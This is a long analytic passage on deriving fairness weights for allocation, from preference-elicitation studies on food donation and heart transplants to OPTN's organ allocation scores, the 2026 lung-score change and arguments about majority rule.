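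Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in distance from the donor, local poverty, time since the last donation and similar factors. An algorithm estimated each person's weights with a model similar to the logit model but with normally distributed random errors. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, including exceptions, and test it on new pairs. Writing a rule lets people who think in thresholds state them, which they can't do through pairwise choices alone. Participants then saw example decisions from the estimated model and from their own rule, and picked the one that represented them better.

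For each new donation, every participant's model ranks all the recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. The dispatcher sees the top recommendations, along with their average rank in each stakeholder group, and makes the final decision.

When Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on past donations, it favoured recipients in greater need more than the dispatchers had, without making drives longer overall. In interviews, participants said they trusted the algorithm and considered it fair, and they had become more sympathetic to the charity's difficulties. Building the models also revealed inconsistencies in how the managers made decisions.

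However, overworked dispatchers are an easy baseline to beat. A program that looked up poverty rates and distances might have done as well, so the result doesn't show that the participants' judgements caused the improvement. A comparison with equal weights, or with a rule written by the staff alone, would have tested this. The interviews are also limited as evidence, because the interviewees had volunteered for the project and spent months helping to build the algorithm.

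### Asking about results instead of decisions

Someone who compares two recipients has to guess the combined effect of such choices over a year. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue that asking people for these comparisons confuses means with ends. They instead asked people to compare the yearly results of whole allocation systems, then used an optimisation program to find a policy that achieves the preferred results.

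Each question showed two hypothetical systems and their results on six measures. In one pair, the second system gained 10.4 years of life per donor heart, compared with 9.7 for the first, and had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but it gave 55 fewer transplants to patients from deprived areas. Participants chose one system or answered that the choice was too close to call.

The questions came in two phases. The first, of up to 30 questions, worked much like a binary search, with each answer ruling out roughly half of the possible weight vectors. The second phase treated each system's results as a vector and scaled all the vectors to length one, so that the favourite system's vector pointed in the same direction as the person's weights. The program could therefore find the weights by finding the person's favourite among millions of hypothetical systems. It had the person rank a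 small random sample through pairwise choices, discarded every system that could not be the favourite given that ranking, and repeated the process with the rest.

With error-free answers, this method is guaranteed to come close to the true weights. In simulations with noisy answers, its error was 30% smaller than that of a binary search with about as many questions.

The 26 people who finished came from academic communities, and 14 of them had doctorates. They answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 40. Another 22 people gave up after an average of eight questions, so the results may come from unusually patient people.

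Each participant then answered ten more questions, chosen at random. The inferred weights predicted 76% of these answers, or 80% excluding those that were too close to call. As in the breast cancer study, there is no simple baseline to compare this with. A comparison with predictions from the group's average weights would have shown whether it was worth measuring each person separately.

Zilberstein and colleagues also took the 13 participants who had explained their answers in writing and gave language models both the answers and the explanations. The best language model method correctly predicted 79.2% of these participants' further answers, and the weighted sum predicted 82.3%. The researchers take this as support for the additive model, but the difference is four answers out of 130.

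They then averaged the weights and trained a neural network to allocate hearts. The network learned to imitate the choices that, in hindsight, would have maximised the weighted sum in the first three months of 2019. They compared it with the existing American policy, and with a rule that always picks the patient predicted to gain the most years of life, by simulating the rest of 2019 with real patient records.

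| Measure | Mean weight | Existing policy | Most life years | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, biologically hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Transplant rate, deprived areas | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
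| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Share of the best possible score | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The "best possible score" is what an allocator who knew the future could have achieved. Zilberstein and colleagues conclude that the new policy is much better aligned with human values than the existing one. But the score is the same weighted sum they trained the policy to maximise, and they do not report asking anyone which policy they preferred.

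The comparison with the existing policy also depends very little on the survey. The new policy does better on every measure except distance, so only someone who cared a great deal about distance would prefer the existing one. The life-years rule, which needs no survey, achieves over 90% of the improvement in the score. Taking the other measures into account helps most clearly by raising transplant rates for patients who are hard to match or come from deprived areas.

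Survival without a transplant has the second-highest weight, but that weight has almost no effect because this survival rate is nearly the same under all three policies. In the survey pair described above, the two systems differed on this measure by 14 percentage points. Zilberstein and colleagues asked about hypothetical systems so that the weights would still be usable when medicine or the supply of hearts changes, but this meant participants spent part of their effort on a trade-off that these policies don't involve.

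### Why the scale of each person's weights matters

Zilberstein and colleagues describe scaling each participant's vector to length one and then taking the mean. They note that the vectors need some common scale before averaging, and that making each person's weights sum to one would also work. The choice of scale affects how much influence each person has.

As in the earlier examples with minorities, people who spread their weight over several measures have more influence when vectors have length one than when weights sum to one. If one participant cares only about years of life and another weights all six measures equally, the mean weight on years of life is 0.41 with vectors of length one (after rescaling the mean to sum to one) and 0.58 with weights that sum to one. The choice of scale could also affect the weight on hard-to-match patients. That weight had a mean of only 0.10 but a standard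 deviation of 0.16, so a few participants must have weighted these patients heavily.

Each scale has an advantage. Making weights sum to one gives everybody the same number of points to distribute. If two people's weight vectors are instead scaled to length one, their average has a direction exactly halfway between theirs, so each person wins half of their disputes if differences between options are equally common in every direction.

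A third possibility is to give everyone the same amount at stake in the actual decision. For the three kidney judges, with weights of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1 on predictive equality, the weighted gaps of the two versions differ by 0.015 for each of the first two judges and by 0.255 for the third. Under the ordinary mean, the third judge outweighs the other two and Version 1 wins. If we rescale each judge's scores so that the version they prefer gets 1 and the other gets 0, Version 2 wins by two to one, because averaging these scores is the same as taking a majority vote. With more than two options, each judge's scale also depends on which options are included. Adding a predictor that one judge finds terrible widens that judge's range, which reduces their influence on the choice between the others.

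Zilberstein and colleagues defend the mean by arguing that it maximises total welfare, but their argument, like Harsanyi's, depends on having the right common scale. This form of the problem doesn't arise in the food project because the Borda count uses only rankings, but it therefore ignores how strongly people feel.

### Letting recipients report how much they mind inequality

The participants in the heart study weighed results for other people. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, analyse cases where the people who report preferences also receive the goods. Normally, a planner asks each person $i$ how much they value each item and maximises the sum of utilities $u_i$. Here the planner also asks how much they mind inequality, and maximises the sum of

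$$v_i = u_i - \alpha_i I_i^{+} - \beta_i I_i^{-}.$$

$I_i^{+}$ measures how far others are ahead of person $i$, and $I_i^{-}$ measures how far person $i$ is ahead of others, both averaged over everyone else. The weights $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ measure how much person $i$ minds each gap. The formula comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt.

For example, suppose two clinics share a day of scanner time, worth 10 to clinic A and 8 to clinic B. The standard method gives A the whole day. Moving a small share $s$ of the day to B lowers the total utility by $2s$ but narrows the gap by $18s$, which raises the sum of the $v_i$ if $\beta_A + \alpha_B$ exceeds $2/18 \approx 0.11$. With $\beta_A = 0.1$ and $\alpha_B = 0.2$, the planner keeps moving time until both clinics have a utility of 4.44. The sum of utilities falls from 10 to 8.89, while the sum of the $v_i$ rises from 7 to 8.89.

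Shirali and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the proportional loss in total utility grows in line with people's aversion to inequality but does not depend on the number of people. However, if the planner requires that nobody prefer another person's share, the loss can approach 100% as the number of people grows. The gain in the sum of the $v_i$ can be many times larger than the loss in total utility.

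One person can still lose heavily. Clinic A's utility falls by more than half, and even $v_A$, which includes its dislike of inequality, drops from 9 to 4.44. With $n$ people, one person's utility can fall to about $1/n$ of its original value. Shirali and colleagues point out that this tends to happen when everyone values the items almost equally and the standard method gives nearly everything to one person, so the problem may be the starting point.

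People can also gain by misreporting how much they dislike inequality. If clinic B does not mind inequality at all and says so, $\beta_A$ alone is too small to stop A from keeping the whole day, but B can get more than half of it by claiming that $\alpha_B = 0.2$. Shirali and colleagues show that suitable payments make it best for people to report honestly, but a transplant system could hardly charge patients for what they report. The work is purely theoretical and assumes that people can put numbers on their dislike of inequality. This may be optimistic, given how many participants in the breast cancer study struggled to say how much worse one error was than another.

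### Training a rule to win votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a rule to be popular, without using weights over fairness criteria. In each of the ten rounds of their four-player game, one player gets 10 coins and the other three each get the same amount, from 2 to 10. Players choose how much to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players.

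The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate people, using data from about 4,000 earlier players. They then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to find the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. New players with real money at stake played ten rounds under the trained rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use for some bonus rounds. Each rule's chance of being used equalled its share of the group's votes, as in a random dictatorship, so nobody had a reason to vote strategically.

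| Rival rule | Votes for the trained rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Payment in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Payment in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on simulated self-interested players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 63.3% |

The referees were 61 former players who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. The researchers tested them only in games where one player had 10 coins and the others had 4. The trained rule was not the most popular in every condition. In the most unequal games, it got 47.4% of the votes against the third rival, which is not reliably different from half.

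The trained rule also rewards players for the fraction of their own coins they contribute, but it pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. Human referees gave poorer players too little credit for contributing a large fraction of the few coins they had.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority at the expense of a minority. They consider the problem less serious in this game because the disadvantaged players outnumber the single rich player, and they suggest adding protections to the training objective, much as laws protect minorities. They also say they do not intend the method to replace human government.

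In unequal games, the rule trained on self-interested players paid mostly the three poorer players and neglected the rich one. The rich player soon stopped contributing, everybody earned less, and the rule lost the vote. So in this game the minority was protected because the majority needed its money. Older patients on a kidney waiting list have nothing comparable to withhold, so a rule trained to win votes might well neglect them.

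### Prediction, satisfaction and fair outcomes

These projects used different tests of success, and a system can pass one and fail another. The heart study tested whether the weights predict a person's further choices. Passing that test supports the measurement but doesn't show that people would like the policy built from the weights. A more direct test would show participants the simulated results of the actual policies and check whether the weights predict which policy they choose.

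The food project and the voting game tested whether people were satisfied with the rule. Players' votes, cast with money at stake after they had played under both rules, are better evidence of satisfaction than interviews. But a vote for a rule is not necessarily a judgement that it is fair. The best predictor of a player's vote was their payout relative to their starting coins, and adding a measure of inequality did not improve the predictions. The players also said which referee they thought was fairer, but the researchers had trained the rule to win votes, not to be judged fair.

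To test whether an outcome is fair, researchers need a standard that does not come from the weights under test. Lee and colleagues used need and distance, and Koster and colleagues compared total earnings and inequality. These measures avoid the circularity of the heart study's score, but someone still has to choose them and decide how to balance them.

Robertson and Salehi (2020) argue in *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, a paper on assigning students to schools, that participation based on individual preferences may hold back distributive justice. An algorithm could predict every family's ranking perfectly and give nearly all of them their first choice. But if poorer families rank only the schools they can reach, and those schools are worse, their children still get a worse education. Robertson and Salehi want participation to be more expressive and inclusive. Shirali and colleagues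 present their approach as a step in this direction, since it lets people express views about the overall result as well as their own share. It would help the poorer families only if enough people cared about the inequality and reported that concern honestly.

Who judges the finished system also matters. Koster and colleagues had new players vote, rather than the people whose behaviour they had used for training. Similarly, the food charity could ask the people who eat the donated food, and the developers of a transplant system could ask patients on the waiting list who had not taken part in the survey.

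## Weights for allocating donor organs in the United States

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules for allocating deceased donors' organs in the United States. It has tried to set weights for the whole country, whereas the food charity and the heart researchers each designed a rule for a single project. The OPTN asked people involved in transplantation how much urgency, expected survival, access and distance should count, and planned to use their answers in a score that ranks patients for each organ.

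### From categories to a score

Under the older approach, a patient's place in the queue depends on categories with hard boundaries, such as whether the patient is inside or outside a circle around the donor's hospital. A patient just outside the circle can rank below a less urgent patient just inside it. Continuous distribution is OPTN's plan to replace these categories with a score,

$$S = \sum_l w_l\, r_l,$$

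where $r_l$ is the patient's rating on attribute $l$, from 0 to 1, and $w_l$ is that attribute's share of the available points. This is the additive model again, except that higher is better. Patients now lose points gradually with distance instead of all at once at the edge of a circle.

Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, describes two parallel tasks. Committees of experts build the rating scales, which turn clinical data into ratings. The other task is setting the weights, which data alone cannot determine. Federal rules give OPTN several goals that can conflict, such as helping the most urgent patients and getting the longest survival from each organ. The legal and ethical documents call for a balance between equity and utility but do not specify an exact one.

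OPTN asked its community for value judgements only where it could not compare criteria on a common scale. Blood type and antibodies both affect how likely a patient is to find a compatible donor, so OPTN can use clinical data to weight them relative to each other. But deciding how many years of expected survival would justify passing over someone who has waited for a decade requires a value judgement.

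### The analytic hierarchy process

OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Participants compare two attributes at a time and rate how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely important). The analyst treats each rating as a ratio between two weights. These ratings provide more information than a plain choice between the attributes, but participants in the breast cancer study found this kind of question hard.

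Suppose a participant answers that attribute A is 3 times as important as B, B is twice as important as C, and A is 6 times as important as C. The analyst puts these ratios and their reciprocals in a matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 & 6 \\ 1/3 & 1 & 2 \\ 1/6 & 1/2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row compares one attribute with all three. The geometric mean of the first row is $\sqrt[3]{1\cdot 3\cdot 6} = 2.62$, and the means of the other rows are 0.87 and 0.44. Dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. (Saaty's own method uses the matrix's principal eigenvector, which gives the same weights when there are three attributes.)

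These weights reproduce every answer, because $3 \times 2 = 6$. If the participant instead says that A is only twice as important as C, the answers are inconsistent, and the weights become 0.55, 0.26 and 0.19. The method spreads the inconsistency evenly across the three answers. The ratios between the new weights are 2.1 for A to B, 1.4 for B to C and 2.9 for A to C, and each differs from the participant's answer by a factor of 1.44.

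The consistency ratio measures how serious such contradictions are. If the analyst multiplies each answer in A's row by the weight of the attribute it refers to, consistent answers make every product equal to A's own weight, so the three products add up to 3 times that weight. In the inconsistent example, they add up to 3.136 times A's weight. This multiple is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$. For $n$ attributes, the consistency ratio is

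$$CR = \frac{(\lambda_{\max}-n)/(n-1)}{RI},$$

where $RI$ is the average value of the numerator for matrices of random answers. For three attributes Saaty put it at 0.58, so the ratio here is $0.068/0.58 = 0.12$. By convention, a ratio above 0.10 is a reason to ask the participant to reconsider.

A low consistency ratio doesn't guarantee accurate weights, though. Someone whose true weights are 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04 considers A 5 times as important as B, B 4 times as important as C, and A 20 times as important as C. The scale stops at 9, so the last answer has to be 9, which makes a strong preference look weaker than it is. The estimated weights are then 0.74, 0.19 and 0.06, but the consistency ratio is still an acceptable 0.06.

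### The kidney and pancreas exercises of 2022

The kidney exercise ran on OPTN's website from 27 January to 23 March 2022, and OPTN also presented it at 11 regional meetings and ten committee meetings. It had 431 participants. Eight attributes make 28 pairs. Seven well-chosen comparisons would determine the weights of a perfectly consistent person, and the others help to average out mistakes.

Participants compared the attributes by judging which patient should get priority. Each attribute had a patient profile, as in the table below.

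| Attribute | Patient profile |
|---|---|
| Medical urgency | has no remaining way to receive dialysis |
| Candidate biology | extremely difficult to match |
| Access for children | under 18 |
| Access for prior living donors | once donated an organ |
| Survival after transplant | an excellent match for a long-lasting kidney |
| Waiting time | has waited 10 to 15 years |
| "Safety net" access | needs a kidney after a liver transplant |
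| Placement efficiency | a short drive from the donor hospital |

When Larkin ranked the attributes by their weights, medical urgency came first and placement efficiency last. In 27 of the 28 pairs, participants on the whole favoured the patient in the higher row of the table. The exception was the choice between children and prior living donors, where opinion was split. The group's overall judgements therefore contained none of the cycles that majority votes can produce.

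The weights depend on the profiles. A patient who has waited 10 to 15 years is an extreme case, and participants might have given waiting time less weight if the profile had described someone who had waited five years. Four days into the exercise, OPTN clarified that the other patient in the placement efficiency profile was a very long flight away. Participants who had already answered might have imagined a shorter distance.

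A high weight also does not mean that an attribute will affect many decisions. One participant said that patients with no access to dialysis are rare, and several suggested handling them as exceptions instead. If such patients are rare, the attribute that ranked first would change the order of few patients on a typical list.

### Who answered, and how much each group counted

Professionals at transplant hospitals made up 65% of the kidney participants. Another 11% were transplant, medical or research professionals who worked elsewhere, 10% were patients, 8% worked for the organisations that recover organs from donors, 6% worked in laboratories that test compatibility, and 1% were members of the public or others. Most of the patient group were transplant recipients or recipients' relatives, so patients still waiting for a transplant were probably less than 5% of all participants. These participants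 were very different from the panel that rated the kidney predictors, which was made up of members of the general public.

Larkin presents one set of weights that counts all participants equally, in which hospital professionals dominate, and another that counts the six groups equally. In the second, the roughly four people in the public group have as much influence as about 280 hospital professionals, so each member of the public counts about 65 times as much as each hospital professional. Professionals still have two thirds of the influence because they make up four of the six groups. Splitting patients into recipients and people on the waiting list would have changed the result again. Larkin found that priorities varied between groups, so the weights depend on how participants are grouped and counted.

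Neither version measures what Americans in general think, because participants volunteered and many had a professional interest in the result. Larkin reminds the committees that the exercise is "not a public opinion survey" and advises them to read the comments alongside the ratings.

The pancreas exercise ran on the same dates and had a similar mix of participants. *Continuous Distribution of Pancreata Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (White, 2022) reports 390 participants, of whom 63% were hospital professionals and 12% patients. They compared six attributes in 15 pairs. Priority for patients who were hard to match ranked first, and placement efficiency again ranked last.

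### When disagreement looks like indifference

To combine answers across people, analysts usually take the geometric mean of everyone's ratios for each pair of attributes. If one person considers A 9 times as important as B and another considers B 9 times as important as A, the ordinary mean of 9 and 1/9 is 4.6 in both directions, so each attribute would be more important than the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions. It would also be 1 if both people considered A and B equally important, so the combined result cannot distinguish strong disagreement from agreement that the attributes are equally important.

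Averages seem to have hidden disagreement in both exercises. In the pancreas exercise, participants compared someone who had waited a long time with someone who needed a whole pancreas. White found wide variation in the answers, but on average the groups rated the two equally. Larkin likewise attributes many of the moderate or equal results for kidneys to variation within groups. Both reports advise the committees to look for pairs on which people disagreed, so a careful reader can spot the disagreement in the charts, though the weights themselves don't show it.

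Disagreement also shifts weight towards attributes that nobody considers important. Suppose one participant makes survival 9 times as important as both candidate biology and waiting time, and another makes biology 9 times as important as both survival and waiting time. Each participant's answers give waiting time a weight of 0.09, but the geometric means of their answers give it 0.14, with 0.43 each for survival and biology.

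This can overrule a preference that both people share. If patient X rates 0.1 higher than patient Y on both survival and biology, and Y rates 0.8 higher on waiting time, X scores 0.018 higher than Y under either person's weights but 0.029 lower under the combined weights. Averaging the two weight vectors directly would have avoided this.

### Weights that depend on the kidney

Many participants commented that the right answer depended on the kidney. The kidney donor profile index (KDPI) uses facts about the donor to estimate how long a kidney will last, and a high index means a shorter expected life. Several people wanted distance to count more for kidneys with a high index or from donors whose hearts had stopped, because long journeys harm these organs more. Another participant would give priority to children for kidneys with an index of up to 20%, and to adults who are extremely hard to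 match for the rest.

One fixed set of weights cannot express these views. Suppose someone wants distance to have a weight of 0.05 for an excellent kidney and 0.30 for a fragile one. They might compromise on about 0.15, which is too high for the first kidney and too low for the second. OPTN could use separate weights for several levels of kidney quality, but repeating all the comparisons for three levels would require 84 questions.

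One participant objected to comparing a child with an adult whom doctors expect to live long, because children generally live longer after a transplant than adults. If participants favoured children partly because of their life expectancy, a score with separate points for childhood and for survival could count that reason twice. In another comment, a participant wrote that prior living donors should win every time, a strict priority that no answer from 1 to 9 can express.

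### From the survey to policy

The kidney committee did not have to follow the results. According to Larkin, it would consider them alongside its own priorities and the legal requirements, then choose weights to be tested in simulations by the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses national transplant data. The report shows the committee members' ratings next to the community's. OPTN planned to consult the public on a kidney proposal in 2023.

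OPTN ran a similar exercise for lungs in 2020, and continuous distribution of lungs is already in operation. The new lung score took effect on 9 March 2023 (Jiang, Alderete and colleagues, 2026). *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review from February 2026, reports that early studies found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list under the new score, without worse short-term survival after transplant. However, patients with blood type O remained at a disadvantage, donor lungs travelled further, and more of them went to patients out of sequence.

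Allocation out of sequence means an organ goes to someone other than the next patient on the ranked list. The organisations that recover organs sometimes do this to place an organ more quickly. This is a problem for any set of weights, because a score has no effect on decisions that bypass it.

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, made this problem a priority. In July 2025, HRSA announced in *Modernization in Action* (2025) that OPTN would pause all new policy work on continuous distribution until it had made meaningful progress on out-of-sequence allocation. In January 2026, HRSA wrote in *A Year in Review* (2026) that the pause would last until corrective work was complete. OPTN had not yet adopted a kidney or pancreas score when the pause began, so the weights from the 2022 exercises had not determined any patient's place in a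 queue.

### The emergency change to the lung score

The lung score stayed in use, but in October 2025 the OPTN Board told its lung committee to propose changes. HRSA's preliminary analyses had linked the rise in out-of-sequence allocation to the score's introduction in 2023. Giving nearby patients more points would put fewer hospitals near the top of each list, which might make it easier to follow the list in order.

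The committee met on 17 November 2025 to consider three options. Each combined a weight for placement efficiency, then 10%, with a new scale for turning distance into points. In simulations of the existing score, the first 25 places on a list typically included patients from 16 hospitals (OPTN, 2025).

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on efficiency | 18% | 15% | 10% |
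| Points fall between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles to | 50% | 25% | 25%, with full points up to 100 miles |
| Hospitals in the first 25 places | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| Change in travel distance | about −100 miles | about −100 miles | about −100 miles |
| Deaths on the waiting list | stable | slight rise, within the margin of error | start of an upward trend |

Option 3 shortened journeys about as much as the others without changing the weight. The distance scale can therefore matter as much as the weight, but participants in the 2022 exercises were asked only about weights, and the scales were left to the committees.

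An SRTR representative warned the committee that more weight on efficiency could undo some of the help the score gives to patients with biological disadvantages. Shorter patients already had less access to transplants, which particularly affects women, and having blood type O as well compounds the disadvantage. Other members doubted that distance was the main cause of the delays. Each hospital has an hour to answer a first offer and then half an hour for each patient, so one member calculated that working through the first 20 places could take at least 11 hours, however close the hospitals were. Out-of-sequence allocation had also been falling without any change in policy.

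Twelve members recommended keeping the existing score and monitoring the trend, and the summary records no votes for any of the three options at that stage. The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if they had to. Nine chose option 2 and three abstained.

On 20 November 2025, the Board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight on placement efficiency to 15% as an emergency measure. The Board's summary (OPTN, 2025) acknowledges that out-of-sequence allocation was already falling back toward its level before the 2023 score, but some members questioned whether the improvement would last once people no longer felt observed. A later summary (OPTN, 2026) describes the vote as a response to a directive from HRSA.

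Directors of lung transplant programmes in California and Washington said the new score took effect on 7 May 2026, and HRSA's *May 2026 update* (2026) confirms that it is in force. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the weights before and after the change.

| Part of the lung score | From 2023 | From May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival on the waiting list | 25% | 23.6% |
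| Expected survival after transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
| Candidate biology (blood type, antibodies, height) | 15% | 14.2% |
| Access for children and prior living donors | 25% | 23.6% |
| Placement efficiency | 10% | 15% |

OPTN also replaced the two distance scales with a single new one. The Board offset the extra five points by reducing every other weight by the same proportion. Neeraj Sinha, a commenter who works at an OPTN member institution and had earlier criticised the change, argued in June 2026 that this reduction was unlikely to matter much because the other attributes keep the same weights relative to each other.

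Placement efficiency, which favours nearby patients, used to count for less than candidate biology and now counts for more. A patient with all the points for biology and none for efficiency used to beat an otherwise equal patient with all the points for efficiency and none for biology by 15 points to 10, but now loses by 14.2 to 15. Few real pairs differ that much, but the change also helps the nearer patient when the differences are smaller. In both 2022 exercises, participants preferred a patient who was extremely hard to match over one who lived nearby. Those exercises were about kidneys and pancreases, though, and lungs survive for less time outside the body than kidneys do, so the same people might have given distance more weight for lungs.

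### The patient groups' complaint

On 24 February 2026, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) wrote to HRSA and OPTN with the support of 17 other patient groups. It complained that the Board appeared to have overridden the unanimous advice of its expert committee, and that patients had heard nothing about when they could comment or when the change would take effect. The foundation also argued that out-of-sequence allocation of lungs had largely resolved itself.

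The committee's votes support the main complaint, since its first recommendation was to change nothing. The Board did adopt the weight and distance scale that the committee preferred if change was unavoidable, but that preference was not an endorsement. According to the Board's own summary, the committee was unanimously uncomfortable with changing the system at that time.

In the simulations, deaths on the waiting list rose only slightly under option 2, and the rise was within the margin of error. The evidence is therefore less clear than the Foundation suggested when it wrote in its letter that the simulations showed the change would worsen mortality on the list. The change may still be unsafe, because, as the SRTR representative pointed out, deaths on the list are too rare to reveal an effect quickly, and patients who wait longer may survive until their transplant but be much sicker by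 then.

The public could comment only after the change was in force. HRSA's *June 2026 update* (2026) gives 3 July as the deadline for comments. Shortly before the deadline, the Lung Transplant Foundation reported that nearly 350 people had used its template to object. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation also objected, arguing that OPTN had not provided rigorous evidence of either the problem or the remedy. The template letters show that many people cared enough to respond, but they are a poor way to measure weights because they share most of their wording and their senders all came through one campaign.

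Under the Board's resolution, the emergency change expires in May 2027, 12 months after taking effect, unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces it after considering public comments. In late November 2026, HRSA listed two policies on patient safety and the experience of donor families that the Board had approved on 6 November, but it listed no final decision on the lung score.

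## Whether majority support justifies a fairness weighting

The dispute over the lung score was partly about which weights were best and partly about who had the right to set them. Surveys raise both issues too, because a hospital that adopts a popular weighting could be making any of three claims:

- Most people favour these weights.
- These weights are right.
- The hospital may legitimately impose these weights, even on patients who disagree.

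A fairness weighting can have majority support, be chosen by a body with the proper authority, or be just, without meeting either of the other two conditions. A majority can favour unjust weights, and a regulator with the proper authority can choose badly, as parliaments do when they pass bad laws. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI alignment, separates the legitimacy of a process from the quality of the norms it produces, and notes that majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms.

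Surveys directly show only what the people they represent favour. If the weights come from averaging or from a pooled model, the hospital needs separate evidence that most people favour them, because the result can go against the majority, as the mean did with the three kidney judges. To conclude that popular weights are right or legitimate, the hospital needs a further argument, either that everyone deserves an equal say or that large groups tend to judge well.

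### The argument from equal say

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends majority decisions in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), which argues that elected legislatures should have the last word on disagreements about rights. He imagines a citizen who has to live with a decision she reasonably thinks is wrong, and who asks why these particular people got to decide and why the views of those who agreed with her did not count for more. In a democracy, she had an equal part in electing the legislators, and majority voting gives each opinion the most weight possible while weighting all opinions equally. She can accept that she had a fair say even if she still thinks the decision is wrong.

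The patient and the surgeon who disagree about the kidney predictor are in a similar position. Both have reasonable views, and the hospital can use only one version at a time. An expert who sets the weights alone has more influence than the patient and owes the patient an explanation. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Christiano adds that people's judgements about justice tend to favour their own interests and experience. Someone without a vote therefore has reason to fear that others will overlook their interests. An equal vote lets everybody see that the institution treats them as equals.

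For two options, a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952 supports majority rule by showing that only majority rule meets four conditions. The procedure must give a result, possibly a tie, for any pattern of votes. As WhyDoMath's *Generalizing Majority Rule* explains, it must also treat all voters equally and both options equally. If an option that is tied or ahead gains a vote, it must win. Since voters count equally, only the number of votes for each option matters. An even split must be a tie, because swapping the options' names would leave the numbers unchanged. One voter who switches sides then breaks the tie, and further switches in the same direction cannot reverse the result.

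The requirement to treat both options equally is itself a moral choice. Some constitutions deliberately favour keeping a protection by requiring a two-thirds vote to remove it. A hospital has no reason to be neutral between two versions of a predictor if one would break the law. Waldron defends majority decision for cases where we do not want to favour one outcome in advance.

With three or more options, equal treatment no longer determines a single rule. In *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (2006), Goodin and List show that if each person casts one vote, May's conditions lead to plurality rule, where the option with the most votes wins. They also find that when ballots collect more information, a similar argument supports approval voting, where people may vote for several options. In *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023), Holliday and Pacuit add further conditions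 and arrive at Minimax, which picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. These rules can all give different results, as they do for the following hundred respondents.

| Respondents | Ranking of policies | Policies they approve of |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | A, B, C | A |
| 35 | C, B, A | C |
| 25 | B, C, A | B and C |

Policy A wins under plurality rule with 40 votes, and C wins under approval voting with 60. B wins under Minimax because it beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35. With three or more criteria, there may not be an option that beats all the others, as the earlier cycle showed. A hospital can't defend its result just by saying that it treated everyone equally, since another rule that did the same might have chosen a different policy.

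Waldron's argument is also about legislatures, and a survey lacks much of what makes a legislature's decisions acceptable to those who lose. The 75 respondents were people who had Prolific accounts and were available in December 2023, which is a weak reason for a patient to accept their weights for kidney offers. A random sample of the public would give the patient a better reason, since everyone would have had the same chance of selection. Waldron also values the exchange of reasons. When the House of Commons debated abortion in 1966, even opponents of the bill praised the respect with which others had heard them, whereas survey respondents never hear from the patient.

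A legislature or regulator could adopt weights from a survey, but its authority to do so would come from its own mandate. The OPTN Board likewise acted on its own authority when it overrode its lung committee's advice.

### The argument from the wisdom of crowds

Another argument for following the majority is that majorities are usually right. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if each voter is more likely than not to choose the better of two options, and voters' errors are independent, then the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group. If every respondent has a 60% chance of identifying the fairer predictor, the majority in a group of 11 is right 75% of the time, and the majority in a group of 75 is right 96% of the time. But if each respondent's chance is 40%, the majority in the group of 75 is right 4% of the time. A prejudice that most people share can therefore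 make a large group less reliable than a single person.

Independence is also hard to achieve. Respondents who answer in private can still make the same mistake for the same reason, such as a misleading chart or a stereotype they all grew up with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a more realistic version of the theorem that allows for such common causes. Suppose 70% of surveys have a clear display and 30% have a misleading one, and each respondent is right 60% of the time with the clear display and 40% of the time with the misleading one. The majority of a panel of 75 is then right in about 68% of surveys, and no panel of any size can do better than 70%.

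The theorem requires less accuracy from each person when there are three or more options. A plurality of a large group will find the best option as long as each person is more likely to choose it than any other single option. With three options, a 40% chance is enough if the other two have 30% each. But weights are numbers, and averaging people's answers is reliable only if their errors cancel out. Suppose the right weights on three criteria are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the display hides gaps on the third criterion, so people report 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on average. A larger survey would estimate those averages more precisely but wouldn't correct the error.

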